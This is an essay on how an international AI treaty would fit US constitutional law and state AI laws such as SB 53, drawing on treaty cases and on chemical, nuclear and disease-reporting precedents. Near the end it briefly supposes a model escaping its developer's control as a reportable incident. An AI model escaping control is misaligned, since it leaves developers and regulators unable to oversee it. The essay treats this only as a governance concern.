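Under US precedent, some treaties need a statute before they take effect as domestic law. Critics object that the Supremacy Clause makes all treaties supreme law, with no such exception. Ted Cruz, who argued *Medellin* for Texas and later led the Senate campaign for a moratorium on state AI laws, answered in the Federalist Society's *Medellin v. Texas, Part I* that the distinction between the two kinds of treaty is at least 200 years old. The critics' reading of the clause is plainer, but Cruz is right about the precedents,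 so treaty drafters have to work with them.

Mexico went back to the International Court of Justice, which in July 2008 ordered the United States to take all necessary measures to prevent Medellín's execution while the court considered Mexico's new request. Texas executed him on 5 August. In January 2009 the court held unanimously that the United States had breached the order, and it confirmed that the duties under Avena still applied. It also said that Avena had never required American courts to give the judgment direct effect, and that the United States could choose its own means so long as it achieved the result. Members of Congress later introduced bills to provide the reviews, but none passed.

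An AI treaty modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention would probably put the United States in the same position. Suppose it said that each party "shall adopt the necessary measures" to make developers declare large training runs. The United States would owe those declarations to the other parties from the day the treaty took effect. Until Congress passed a law, however, developers would have no duty under the treaty to make them, and California's and New York's laws would stay in force even where they conflicted with the treaty.

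Negotiators could write a self-executing clause instead. The Supreme Court requires terms showing that the President and Senate meant the treaty to have domestic effect, but no special wording. In *Kolovrat v. Oregon* (1961), for example, the court let Yugoslav heirs inherit property in Oregon under a treaty of 1881, although Oregon law would have prevented it. An AI treaty could similarly forbid states to make a developer publish information that the treaty classifies as secret, and a developer could rely on that clause in court.

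A clause in a self-executing treaty works better for removing state duties than for creating federal ones. The Constitution lets the government spend money only when Congress has appropriated it, and lawyers generally accept that a treaty cannot create a federal crime by itself. A self-executing treaty could therefore stop California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) from collecting certain reports, but it could not by itself fund a federal office to collect them or make it a federal crime to file a false one.

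### Bond v. United States (2014)

In 1998, Congress passed a statute to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2014, the Supreme Court had to decide how much local crime the statute covered.

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made another woman pregnant. She repeatedly spread toxic chemicals on the woman's mailbox, front door knob and car door handles. The only injury was a minor thumb burn. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and she received a six-year prison sentence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014).

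The statute's wording covered Carol Anne Bond's conduct, because it defined a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. The appeals court complained that this definition turned every kitchen cupboard in America into a potential weapons cache, but it upheld her conviction because of Missouri v. Holland.

All nine justices voted to overturn the conviction. Roberts, writing for six of them, avoided the constitutional question. States have the main responsibility for ordinary crime, so he required "a clear indication that Congress meant to reach purely local crimes" and found none. The convention's parties were worried about chemical warfare and terrorism, and neither they nor Congress had any reason to care about an assault that state law already punished. The majority said the statute still covers assassination, terrorism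 and acts that could cause mass suffering.

Broad wording in an AI statute is therefore risky. Suppose Congress made it a crime to develop "dangerous artificial intelligence", and prosecutors used the law against a student who had adapted a small model to harass a classmate. A court would probably read the statute narrowly, as the Supreme Court did in Bond. A law that applies to training runs above 10^26 operations leaves much less doubt about its scope, because local disputes don't involve training runs that large.

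#### The attack on Holland

Three justices agreed that Bond should go free but wanted to limit the treaty power. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined on this point by Clarence Thomas, argued that Congress may pass laws that help the President *make* treaties, such as paying for negotiators, but must use its other powers to carry out a treaty once it exists. Scalia's reading would overrule the sentence in Holland about the validity of the statute. Rosenkranz (2014), in *Bond v. United States*, called Scalia's opinion "a masterpiece" and concluded more broadly that a treaty can never increase the legislative power of Congress. If it could, the President and Senate could enlarge federal power without amending the Constitution by finding a foreign government willing to sign.

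Thomas argued separately that treaties may regulate dealings with other nations but not "purely domestic affairs". Scalia agreed. Samuel Alito mostly agreed, and would limit treaties to matters of "legitimate international concern".

David Golove and Martin Lederman defend Holland in *Stepping back from the precipice in Bond*, published by Just Security. They argue that Holmes wrote only one sentence about Congress's power to carry out treaties because almost everyone since the founding had accepted it, including a unanimous Supreme Court in 1901. They also argue that Scalia's reading of "necessary and proper" would endanger many federal laws that have nothing to do with treaties. They reject Thomas's distinction because it would cast doubt on agreements about human rights, health and the environment, which all concern what a country does within its own borders. They see the Senate as the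 proper safeguard, since 34 senators can block any treaty they think goes too far.

The defenders of *Holland* make the stronger historical argument, but their forecast was too confident. They concluded that the attack on *Holland* had reached "a dead end", partly because Roberts and Anthony Kennedy had declined to join it. Dodge (2014), in *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties*, likewise counted only three votes for limiting the subjects of treaties and two for Scalia's view of Congress's power. Kennedy, Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Stephen Breyer, half of the *Bond* majority, have since left the court, so those counts are weak evidence of how it would vote now.

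An AI treaty would probably satisfy Alito's test, because a model trained in one country can do damage in another. Thomas's test is harder to satisfy. Admitting foreign inspectors and warning China about incidents are plainly dealings with other nations, but a rule about what a Californian company must tell Californian users is much closer to a domestic affair.

### Does Congress need a treaty at all?

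Even on Scalia's view, Congress could carry out a treaty using its other powers, which he called "quite robust". The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states. If that power covers frontier AI, Congress can pass the implementing statute even if the Supreme Court overrules *Missouri v. Holland*.

The bird case shows how much this power has grown. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Missouri v. Holland (1920)* explains that the bird law might have exceeded Congress's powers as judges then interpreted them. Princeton University's *Missouri v. Holland* says a similar federal law would seem "unexceptional" today. Congress has had to decide whether to displace state law on technologies such as nuclear power and genetically modified food (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). One of its usual aims has been to keep conflicting state rules from fragmenting a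 national industry.

There is little doubt about federal power in the commercial case. A frontier developer buys chips made abroad, rents data centres in several states and sells one model to customers everywhere. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation contrasts this with the pork case discussed earlier. A farmer can build special pens for pork bound for California, but a developer cannot afford to train a separate frontier model for each state. This point supports federal power because it shows how national the activity is. The essay uses it against state regulation, where it is a weaker argument because SB 53 and the RAISE Act require plans and reports and do not dictate how to train a model.

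Congress can probably regulate even a huge model that a company trains and uses only inside its own laboratory. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court let Congress limit the wheat a farmer grew to feed his own animals, and in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) it let Congress ban cannabis that patients grew at home. In both cases the local activity, added up across the country, affected an interstate market. A training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars affects the markets for chips, electricity and engineers much more than one farmer's wheat affected the wheat market.

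A student who downloads a free model and alters it on her own computer is a closer case. *Raich* suggests that Congress could cover her as part of a wider scheme for regulating AI models. But in *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the court struck down a ban on carrying guns near schools because carrying a gun is not an economic activity. A law that only punished private possession of certain model weights could face the same objection.

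Congress's authority would be weakest for a ban on research. Some proposed AI treaties would forbid work on more efficient training methods, and a mathematician doing theoretical work is not obviously engaged in commerce. The treaty power might support such a ban, so Missouri v. Holland would matter here. But the mathematician would also invoke the First Amendment, which no treaty can override.

Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, is more doubtful about federal power. He calls it "a live question" whether the ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 fell within the Commerce Clause. His main concern is that it would have blocked state regulation without regulating anyone. A statute requiring developers to declare training runs and report incidents would regulate the companies, so it would avoid most of his objection.

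The Commerce Clause probably supports nearly everything an AI treaty would demand of large companies. Government lawyers should still rely on both the commerce power and the treaty power. In Bond, the government told the trial court that it was not relying on the commerce power, so the Supreme Court never considered whether that power could have supported the conviction.

### Could Congress order Cal OES to forward reports?

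Congress may regulate a developer in California, but under the anti-commandeering rule it may not make California regulate the developer on its behalf. The Supreme Court developed this rule in three cases:

- *New York v. United States* (1992). Congress had told states to arrange for the disposal of radioactive waste according to federal instructions or else take ownership of it. The court held that Congress cannot force a state to choose between two things it has no power to order.
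- *Printz v. United States* (1997). A federal law made local police chiefs and sheriffs check the backgrounds of people buying handguns. The court struck the requirement down, although it was temporary and fairly light.
- *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). Congress had forbidden states to authorise sports betting. The court held that telling a legislature what it may not enact is as unconstitutional as telling it what it must.

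The court's main reason is accountability. If a federal law makes a sheriff do something unpopular, voters may blame the sheriff, and the county has to pay for the work.

Suppose an implementing statute ordered Cal OES to send every incident report to the Department of Commerce within 24 hours. California would rely on Printz, because the statute would make state employees carry out a federal programme. The federal government would have one good reply, which is that Scalia's opinion in Printz expressly left open whether Congress may require states merely to provide information, as a federal law on missing children does. Forwarding a document that Cal OES already holds is less work than checking a gun buyer's background, which the law in Printz required.

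California would probably win, but the Supreme Court has not settled the question. After Murphy, several federal trial judges ruled that a 1996 law barring cities from restricting the flow of immigration information to federal officials was unconstitutional. An order to review reports, investigate incidents or escort inspectors would be much more clearly unconstitutional.

It is unclear whether a treaty would allow the federal government to commandeer state officials, meaning to order them to carry out federal law. Missouri v. Holland held that the Tenth Amendment does not put particular subjects beyond a treaty's reach, but it did not involve orders to state officials, because federal wardens enforced the bird law at issue. The consular convention in Avena comes nearest to an exception, because it requires whoever makes an arrest, usually a local police officer, to tell foreigners about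 their rights. The Supreme Court has not decided whether that duty is constitutional commandeering or not commandeering at all. The reasoning in Printz v. United States concerns the structure of the federal system and does not depend on which federal power Congress uses, so drafters would be unwise to count on an exception for treaties.

Congress has several ways to get the same reports without giving an order.

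1. It could require developers to send a copy to a federal office whenever they report to a state. This is the simplest method, and nothing in the anti-commandeering rule prevents it.
2. It could offer California money to forward the reports, though not a sum so large that the state has no real choice.
3. It could let states keep their own reporting laws on condition that they share what they collect, and preempt the laws of states that refuse. Courts have allowed Congress to offer this kind of choice since the 1980s. Hung points to the Clean Air Act, under which states write their own plans to meet federal standards.
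4. The federal government could simply ask. SB 53 already allows Cal OES to share incident reports, so a written agreement between the two offices would need no new law for those, though it would not be enough for the internal-use summaries.

A voluntary arrangement with a state would be quick to set up, but a new governor could end it, and a national authority that had promised reports to an inspectorate would then have no remedy.

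Under the Supreme Court's decision in Murphy, a preemption clause is valid if it rests on one of Congress's powers and is best read as regulating private parties. The Court's example was a federal law that bars states from regulating air fares, which in substance gives airlines a right to set their own prices. The FRONTIER Act would pass this test fairly easily, because it places federal duties on developers and protects them from certain state duties. A bare moratorium might pass too, if courts read it as giving companies a right to operate free of state AI rules. Hung argues that preemption itself can come close to commandeering, because a law that prevents states from acting takes away a choice that belongs to them, but the Court has not adopted that view.

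### Can foreign policy displace a state law?

Courts have sometimes set aside state laws that interfere with American diplomacy, even when no treaty or statute mentioned those laws. A president who wanted to override SB 53 without Congress would probably start by citing those rulings.

In 1996, Massachusetts barred its agencies from buying from companies that did business in Burma, whose military government was notorious for its abuses. Three months later, Congress passed its own sanctions and gave the President discretion to tighten or lift them. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the federal law displaced the state one, because the President could not offer Burma relief in return for reforms if Massachusetts kept its own sanctions in place regardless.

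*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is a closer parallel to SB 53, because it concerned a Californian disclosure law and a presidential agreement. California required insurers to publish details of policies they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could claim on them. President Clinton had meanwhile agreed with Germany that a foundation, funded by the German government and German companies, would handle such claims. The agreement did not expressly preempt state law, but the Supreme Court struck down California's law by five votes to four, because the law relied on threats when the President had chosen to negotiate.

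States can use the later Medellín decision to distinguish Garamendi. Roberts described the court's decisions on claims settlements as covering "a narrow set of circumstances", in which presidents had long made agreements of the same kind and Congress had acquiesced. Presidents have no such tradition of making agreements about the safety of domestic technology companies.

Whether SB 53 would survive depends on what a president had agreed with China. The incident channel announced in September 2026 does not conflict with SB 53, since a report made under the state law could only help the federal government use the channel. The understanding reached in Shenzhen about human control of military operations does not conflict with it either, because SB 53 does not cover that subject.

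A secrecy agreement would be a harder case. Suppose the President promised Beijing that neither country would let its developers publish details of certain hacking abilities. A developer might cite Garamendi and refuse to publish the transparency report that SB 53 requires. California could answer that the developer may redact the report for security and so satisfy both governments. A court would probably look for that kind of accommodation before striking down SB 53. The confidential reports to Cal OES would not conflict with the promise.

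A joint declaration by the President and Xi Jinping that "excessive regulation" should not slow AI development would be a poor basis for preempting state laws. In *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994), the Supreme Court upheld California's method of taxing multinational companies despite years of objections from foreign governments and the executive branch, because policy statements without the force of law could not invalidate the tax. Executive Order 14365 has the same weakness, and the objections to state AI laws in the order mostly concern domestic business.

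Congress could change this by letting the President tighten or relax limits on American training runs in return for Chinese concessions. A stricter state limit would then reduce what he could offer, much as the Massachusetts law did with Burma. California's proposals to cap the use of AI in designing more capable AI, and to order shutdowns, would be at greater risk of being overridden than SB 53's reporting rules, which would do little to weaken his bargaining position.

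### May a state deal with an inspectorate itself?

California might want to cooperate with an AI inspectorate even if the federal government did not, but the Constitution limits such cooperation. The Treaty Clause of Article I bars states from entering into "any Treaty, Alliance, or Confederation". The Compact Clause requires states to get Congress's consent for any "Agreement or Compact" with another state or a foreign power.

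Since 1893, the Supreme Court has said that the Compact Clause requires states to get Congress's consent only for agreements that would increase their own power at the expense of federal supremacy, although nearly all its cases have involved agreements between states. Read literally, the clause would require an act of Congress before a governor could sign even a student-exchange agreement with a Canadian province.

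The most useful modern test came from California's carbon market, where the state requires large polluters to hold tradable permits for their greenhouse gas emissions. California and Quebec agreed to link their markets so that companies in either place could use permits from the other. The Trump administration sued in October 2019, arguing that the agreement was an unconstitutional treaty or compact and that it interfered with foreign policy.

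California replied that the agreement did not bind it in any important sense because each side could change its own rules or withdraw, according to ELR's *United States v. California* (2020). Legal Planet's *Court Rejects Trump Administration's Cap-and-Trade Lawsuit* (2020) reports that the state also pointed to the many agreements between American states and foreign provinces that nobody had called unconstitutional. In March 2020 Judge William Shubb ruled for California on both the Treaty Clause and the Compact Clause.

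The foreign-policy argument failed in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Track* (2020) explains that the administration said the link undermined a 1987 climate statute and the President's planned withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement. Shubb found that the administration had "failed to identify a clear and express foreign policy" in direct conflict with the carbon market, as quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. court rules that California work with Quebec on CO2 market*. The federal government appealed in September, but the appeals court never ruled on the merits. The decision is encouraging for states, but the law is not settled because one trial judge's decision does not bind any other court.

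The ruling would support modest cooperation on AI. Cal OES could probably compare testing methods with a foreign safety institute, or tell an inspectorate how it classifies incidents, under a memorandum that either side could end. States already sign loose agreements of this type, though these involve much less than sharing a developer's safety reports. For example, Florida and the United Kingdom signed a trade memorandum in November 2023, and British officials named AI among the industries they hoped it would help.

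A promise to admit inspectors would be much riskier. If California bound itself to open data centres to an international team and accept its findings, it would be granting powers that countries normally grant by treaty, and would have trouble arguing that it could withdraw at will. The agreement might also conflict with federal policy more directly than a carbon market did, because President Trump has said he opposes global regulation of AI. California could cite Barclays and argue that a remark does not have the force of law. But a court might be less willing to accept that argument from a state that invited foreign inspectors into laboratories whose work the federal government treats as a matter of national security.

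The states' own laws are another obstacle. SB 53 gives California no clear authority to send developers' reports abroad, so the state would risk exposing trade secrets if it did. New York's law allows broader sharing, so DIGIT has a slightly better argument that it can send reports abroad.

Congress could remove the constitutional doubt by consenting in advance. An implementing statute could let a state office answer an inspectorate's questions or help with a visit, within limits set by the national authority. Under the anti-commandeering rule, the statute could permit this help but not require it. California's legislature would still have to decide whether to help, and it would have to amend SB 53 to let Cal OES hand over what it holds.

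## How have earlier treaties worked alongside American state regulators?

The United States already carries out agreements that require information from places its states regulate. The closest precedents for an AI treaty are the agreements on chemical weapons, nuclear material and disease outbreaks. In each case a federal office has dealt with the international organisation, but the states' role varies widely. States have almost no role under the chemical weapons treaty. A state may license a company that handles nuclear material, but the company's treaty duties are to the federal government. Disease reporting depends on the states, which share what they know largely by choice.

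### Chemical weapons: a separate federal channel

The 1998 implementing Act under which prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond also makes the State Department the United States National Authority, with the Secretary of State as its director, according to *Title 22* of the U.S. Code. The department does not run inspections of commercial plants. In June 1999, President Bill Clinton signed Executive Order 13128, which directed the Commerce Department to write the declaration rules and authorized it to obtain and execute search warrants. Suspected crimes go to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI).

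Companies send their declarations directly to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to BIS's *General Information Regarding Declaration, Reporting, and Advance Notification Requirements*. No state office handles them. BIS may also request information from any company or facility subject to the rules to check its compliance, and the recipient has 30 working days to answer.

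The rules cover every facility in the country except those of the Defense and Energy Departments and of other federal agencies that opt out. BIS's *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* defines "person" to include states and their subdivisions. A state university laboratory that made enough of a listed chemical would therefore have to declare it to Commerce, as a company would.

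A Texas plant that makes phosgene also reports to Texas. A 1986 federal law on emergency planning requires it to give state and local emergency officials and the fire department a yearly inventory of its hazardous chemicals. Texas also regulates its air pollution. None of this counts as a treaty declaration, and Commerce's rules still require the plant to file with BIS, although the 1998 Act directs federal agencies to avoid duplicating reports that other laws require. Firefighters need the inventory to know what is in the tanks, and the OPCW needs the declaration to know how much the plant produced in a year.

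#### An inspection, hour by hour

Suppose the OPCW picks this plant for a routine inspection. BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities* sets out the steps for a plant of its class:

1. The OPCW notifies the State Department at least 120 hours before its team reaches the plant.
2. The State Department sends written notice to the owner and operator within six hours, or as soon as possible after that.
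3. BIS asks whether the plant consents. If it has not agreed within four hours, BIS seeks a warrant.
4. A BIS advance team usually arrives nearby within a day or two and helps the plant prepare if it wants help.
5. A Commerce official leads the American "host team", which escorts the inspectors and decides whether a request to see a particular room or record is reasonable.
6. The inspection lasts up to 24 hours, unless the host team and the inspectors agree to extend it.

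If everyone keeps to these times, the government knows within about ten hours whether it needs a warrant and has about 110 hours left to get one.

The U.S. Code lets the owner refuse consent "for any reason or no reason". The government then asks a federal judge for an administrative warrant, normally without the company present. It must show, among other things, that the plant has to report data under the Act, that the OPCW chose it at random by the agreed method, and that the visit would stay within the yearly limits. The limits are two routine inspections for any one plant of this class and 20 across the country for this class and a broad group of other organic chemicals combined. If the government shows all this, the judge must issue the warrant promptly, even without any suspicion of wrongdoing. Wilfully obstructing an authorised inspection is unlawful.

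The Act makes it harder for inspectors to enter a site when the accusation is more serious. Under the convention, one country may accuse another of a breach and ask for a "challenge inspection" of any site. If the owner of an American site refused, the government would need a criminal warrant, and the accusing country's evidence would have to persuade an American judge that there was probable cause to believe someone had broken the law. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the courts have not had to deal with this problem.

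#### Who may come along

State officials do not escort the inspectors, because the U.S. Code requires escorts to be federal employees, except that contractors may join them at the government's own facilities. An FBI agent must attend, but staff of the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal workplace-safety agency may not. Congress probably wanted to assure companies that a treaty visit would not turn into a pollution or safety inspection. State law applies to the visit only through a rule that inspectors and escorts must follow federal, state and local health and safety regulations on the site. Texas can still inspect the plant under its own powers, but it must do so separately from the treaty visit.

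States do not get regular access to the declarations either. The Act exempts companies' confidential information from the Freedom of Information Act and allows its disclosure to the OPCW, other parties to the convention, committees of Congress, and federal agencies enforcing any law. It also allows disclosure in the national interest, usually after 30 days' notice to the company. A federal employee who knowingly gives the information to anyone else risks up to five years in prison, so federal officials would hesitate to share a declaration with a state official.

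The secrecy is incomplete, because a federal agency barred from attending an inspection can still receive the information afterwards to enforce its own laws. An AI company would probably press for stricter limits on this sharing. OpenAI, for example, which California's Attorney General is suing, would not want its answers to a treaty inspector to become evidence in that case.

#### What went wrong

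The federal government, not the states, was responsible for the main failures. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the Act implementing it for another 18 months, and the Commerce Department did not issue its declaration rules until the end of 1999. Inspections of American commercial plants began only in 2000, by which time companies in other member countries had been admitting inspectors for years.

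Congress also wrote exemptions into the Act. The President may refuse any inspection he decides may threaten national security, although the convention gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection. Samples that inspectors collect in the United States may not leave the country for analysis. A central federal authority made the system orderly, but the United States still did not fully comply with the convention. Other governments could copy these exemptions, and the United States would find it hard to object.

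### Nuclear material: state licences, federal treaty duties

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the federal government almost complete control over civilian nuclear materials. Congress added section 274 in 1959 so that states could take over part of the work. A state that does so signs an agreement with what is now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and is called an "Agreement State".

Indiana became the latest of the 41 Agreement States when its governor and the NRC's chairman signed an agreement on 24 September 2026, according to WBAA's *Indiana will oversee some radioactive materials under new federal agreement* (2026). The state took over 213 licences held by hospitals, universities, manufacturers, drilling companies and others. The NRC administers about 10 per cent of the country's more than 18,000 licences for radioactive materials, and the Agreement States issue the rest.

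#### How a state takes over

The governor first writes to the NRC to ask for an agreement. Before approving it, the NRC must find that the state's programme will adequately protect public health and safety and is compatible with federal rules. It also publishes the draft agreement for comment. Indiana's governor applied in January 2026, and the process took about eight months, though the state had to prepare its laws and staff before he applied.

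An agreement gives a state authority over only some nuclear materials. According to the NRC, these include uranium, certain by-products of nuclear reactions, and plutonium or enriched uranium in amounts too small to sustain a chain reaction. The NRC keeps authority over nuclear power plants, federal agencies and federally recognised tribal lands. States handle most of the licences, but not those for the facilities where an accident could do the most damage.

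The federal government can take the work back. Section 274 requires the NRC to review state programmes periodically and lets it suspend or end an agreement if needed to protect public health and safety. Idaho gave up its agreement voluntarily in 1991, and the NRC resumed licensing there. Licensees still had a regulator because the NRC already had the staff and legal powers to take over.

The compatibility requirement can also stop a state from setting stricter rules. The NRC is considering dropping a rule that makes licensees keep radiation exposure as low as they reasonably can, even below the legal limit. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told WBAA that Indiana could not then give workers stricter protection. For basic radiation limits, section 274 works much like ceiling preemption, except that state officials enforce the federal standard.

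#### How treaty duties bypass the state licence

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses checks called safeguards to verify that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the United States to accept safeguards, because it recognises the country as a nuclear-weapon power. The United States volunteered to accept them, partly to show other countries that safeguards would not put their companies at a disadvantage. Its main safeguards agreement took effect in 1980, followed in 2009 by an Additional Protocol that widened the information and access the country offers.

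These duties stay federal even when the NRC hands its licensing work to a state, which is then called an Agreement State. eCFR's *Safeguards on Nuclear Material*, which reproduces Part 75 of the NRC's regulations, applies them to everyone "licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or an Agreement State". Utah, for example, is an Agreement State that licenses uranium mills, so a mill there has duties under both its state license and the federal rules.

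1. The mill applies to Utah for its licence. The NRC's *Agreement States* tells applicants to file with state officials and not with the NRC.
2. Utah sets the licence conditions, inspects the mill and can penalise it for endangering workers or the public.
3. Within 30 days of starting an activity that the Additional Protocol covers, the mill informs the NRC. It then reports on the site to the NRC on a federal form.
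4. If the IAEA wants to visit, it tells the State Department, which tells the NRC. The NRC notifies the mill in writing.
5. The mill may not admit an inspector until the NRC has confirmed the inspector's credentials. If someone unexpected claims to be from the IAEA, the mill must call the NRC within an hour.
6. An NRC employee accompanies the inspectors throughout, and the mill's own staff may come too.

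The regulations on inspection notices, credentials and escorts give Utah no task at any of these stages.

The NRC would normally impose safeguards duties on a company by amending its licence, but it cannot amend a licence that Utah issued. NRC's *Compliance with requirements of US/IAEA Safeguards Agreement* solves this by having the NRC issue orders directly to the licensee under section 274m of the Act, which preserves federal power over national security matters in Agreement States. The orders require nothing of Utah, so they raise no anti-commandeering problem, and the mill cannot use its state licence as an excuse for not complying.

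The federal government also keeps accounts of nuclear material. Under the heading "Continued Commission Authority in Agreement States", Lexaris' *10 CFR Part 150*, a copy of the relevant regulations, covers reports to the NRC on transfers and stocks of nuclear material. These reports feed a national accounting database described in the NRC's *International Safeguards*. If a state failed to pass on its files, the federal government would still have the figures it must give the IAEA.

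#### What went wrong

International inspectors have done little to test this arrangement. The IAEA has limited money and spends most of it in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, so it has inspected few American sites. The United States also excludes places and activities of direct national security significance from inspection. Most Agreement State licensees hold medical or industrial sources of little interest to the IAEA. The split is clear in law, but there is little evidence of how it would work if inspectors came often and the licensee objected.

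Domestic licensing has been tested harder, and neither the NRC nor the states proved reliably more careful. In 2007, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, set up sham companies and applied for licences to buy radioactive material. The NRC granted one within a month without visiting. In Maryland, an Agreement State, officials said they wanted to see the premises, and GAO withdrew its application. When GAO repeated the exercise with sham companies several years later, the NRC and one state refused them, but another state granted a licence.

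### Disease outbreaks: reporting by consent

The International Health Regulations are binding rules that the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in their present form in 2005. They require countries to detect outbreaks that could cross borders and report them quickly to the WHO. Unlike the chemical and nuclear agreements, they do not provide for inspectors, and WHO experts may visit a country only with its consent.

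A national government has 48 hours to assess an urgent report. If the event may be an international emergency, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of completing the assessment. A few diseases, such as smallpox and a new type of human influenza, always require notice. For other events, officials ask four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
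- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

Two yeses are enough to require notice.

In the United States, state laws require doctors and laboratories to report certain diseases to state or local health departments. The states then send data, mostly without patients' names, to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal disease agency. An association of state epidemiologists works with the CDC to decide which diseases belong on the national list, but the list does not legally oblige states to report, so the CDC relies on professional habit, grants to health departments and help from its laboratories. While the United States belonged to the WHO, an operations centre in the Department of Health and Human Services sent the formal notice.

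#### The American reservation

When the United States accepted the International Health Regulations in 2006, it attached a reservation, a statement that limits the duties a country takes on. It reserved the right to carry out the regulations in a way consistent with its "fundamental principles of federalism". Where duties to maintain the capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks belong to the states, the federal government promised only to bring those duties to their notice "with a favorable recommendation".

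The reservation probably excuses the federal government if a state lets its laboratories decay, but it is less clear whether it excuses a late notice to the WHO. The reservation's detailed part does not mention notification, although a government lawyer could rely on the broad first sentence. In practice the question seldom matters, because the 24-hour deadline for notice starts when the national government finishes its assessment. If a state took three weeks to report a cluster of cases, the federal government could still notify the WHO on time.

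An AI treaty could easily repeat this flaw if it counted the hours to its deadline from a federal assessment. The deadline would have to start when the developer discovers the event, and the federal government would need a right to be told about it.

#### Fast warnings, slow data

The system has worked well for alarming individual cases. In spring 2009, a ten-year-old boy in San Diego County caught an unfamiliar influenza virus. The CDC identified it on 15 April and found the same virus in a girl from a neighbouring county on 17 April. The United States notified the WHO on 18 April, about three days after the first finding, which is the total time the 48-hour and 24-hour limits allow. But the boy had been ill since late March, so the legal deadlines covered only the last part of the delay between his illness and the notification.

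Relying on states has worked less well when the federal government needed large amounts of routine data. During the COVID-19 pandemic, states used different definitions and systems, and many records lacked the patient's race or ethnicity. The CDC had to negotiate agreements with states before it could receive their vaccination data, and some states objected to sharing details that could identify people. The agency had to negotiate again during the 2022 mpox outbreak, when its director complained publicly that it had no authority to require the data.

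Congress showed in 2020 that it could bypass the states when it required every laboratory that tested for COVID-19 to report its results as the federal health secretary directed. The duty lapsed with the public health emergency in May 2023. Laboratories then reported less data, and the CDC stopped publishing its national count of cases.

Access to sites has been another weakness. In 2024, a dairy worker in Texas caught bird flu, apparently from infected cattle. The United States notified the WHO on 1 April, within days of the laboratory result. But investigators could not study the farm where the worker was employed, which limited what the WHO could learn about how the infection happened. The CDC generally needs a state's invitation before it sends a team.

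#### After leaving the WHO

President Trump gave notice in January 2025 that the United States would leave the WHO, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. It is unclear whether the health regulations still bind the country. They set out how a non-member of the WHO can join them and later withdraw, but they have no clear rule for a member that leaves the organisation. The United States may stay bound until it also withdraws from the regulations, or its duties may have ended with its membership.

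In 2024, the WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations to require each country to name a national authority to coordinate how the rules are carried out at home, in addition to the office that exchanges messages with the WHO. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, arguing that they threatened its sovereignty, so they do not bind it. They took effect for most other countries that September.

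The day after the withdrawal, California announced that it had joined a WHO network that shares expertise and sends specialists to outbreaks. Membership does not make the state a party to the health regulations or let it give notice on behalf of the country. The ruling on California's carbon market would support this kind of loose cooperation. California's decision to join shows that a state may seek its own connection to an international body when the federal government gives up the national one.

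### How well the precedents fit AI

| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear safeguards | Disease outbreaks, before the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects the data | Commerce, directly from plants | The NRC, directly from licensees | States, which mostly share by consent |
| Who deals with the international body | State Department | State Department and NRC | Department of Health and Human Services |
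| Who admits inspectors | Commerce-led team, with a warrant if needed | NRC, which confirms credentials and sends an escort | No right of inspection |
| What states do | Regulate the same plants for other purposes | License and inspect most users | Hold the information and lead the response |
| Main weakness | Late start; broad federal exemptions | Few inspections to test it | Gaps in routine data |

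AI's current situation is most like that of disease reporting, because state offices receive the reports and choose whether to share them. Experience with disease reporting suggests that a state would probably pass on a frightening incident within days. It gives much less reason to expect complete, uniform quarterly declarations from offices that use different forms and answer to different governors.

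The reasons for relying on states are also weaker for AI. A new disease may first appear in any of thousands of clinics, which already report to local health departments. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and a federal office could ask them for information directly. A state with an outbreak also has reason to report it, because it wants the CDC's laboratories and advice and its own residents are usually the first to suffer. A state with a large AI company might worry more about losing the company, particularly if the people at risk live elsewhere. Outbreaks are also hard to hide for long because people get sick, while a thief can copy model weights without the public noticing.

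The nuclear arrangement offers a better legal technique. A federal rule could require every large developer, including those registered in New York or Illinois, to declare its training runs to a federal office and admit inspectors that the office has approved. The states could keep reviewing safety plans and audits under their existing laws.

But safety and treaty duties would be harder to separate for AI. A state radiation inspector mostly checks whether workers are safe, while the IAEA checks whether any uranium is missing. An AI incident would often matter for both purposes. If a model escaped its developer's control, California would want a report to protect the public, and a treaty partner would want one to judge the danger abroad. Both governments would question the same engineers about the same logs, perhaps under different deadlines and secrecy rules.

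The federal government first controlled nuclear materials itself, then handed regulation of the less dangerous ones to states that met its standards. In AI, by contrast, the states acted first, and their laws cover the most powerful models. To copy section 274 fully, Congress would have to displace those laws and then offer some of the work back to the states. California would be unlikely to welcome that, especially if "compatible" came to mean that its rules could not be stricter than federal ones. The NRC also had expert staff who could take over when Idaho left, but no federal AI office yet has the legal powers to take over from a state.

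Nuclear safeguards also depend on physical quantities. Inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with the company's books. They could count the chips in a data centre in much the same way, but a trained model can exist in many places at once, so weighing or counting would not reveal a missing copy.

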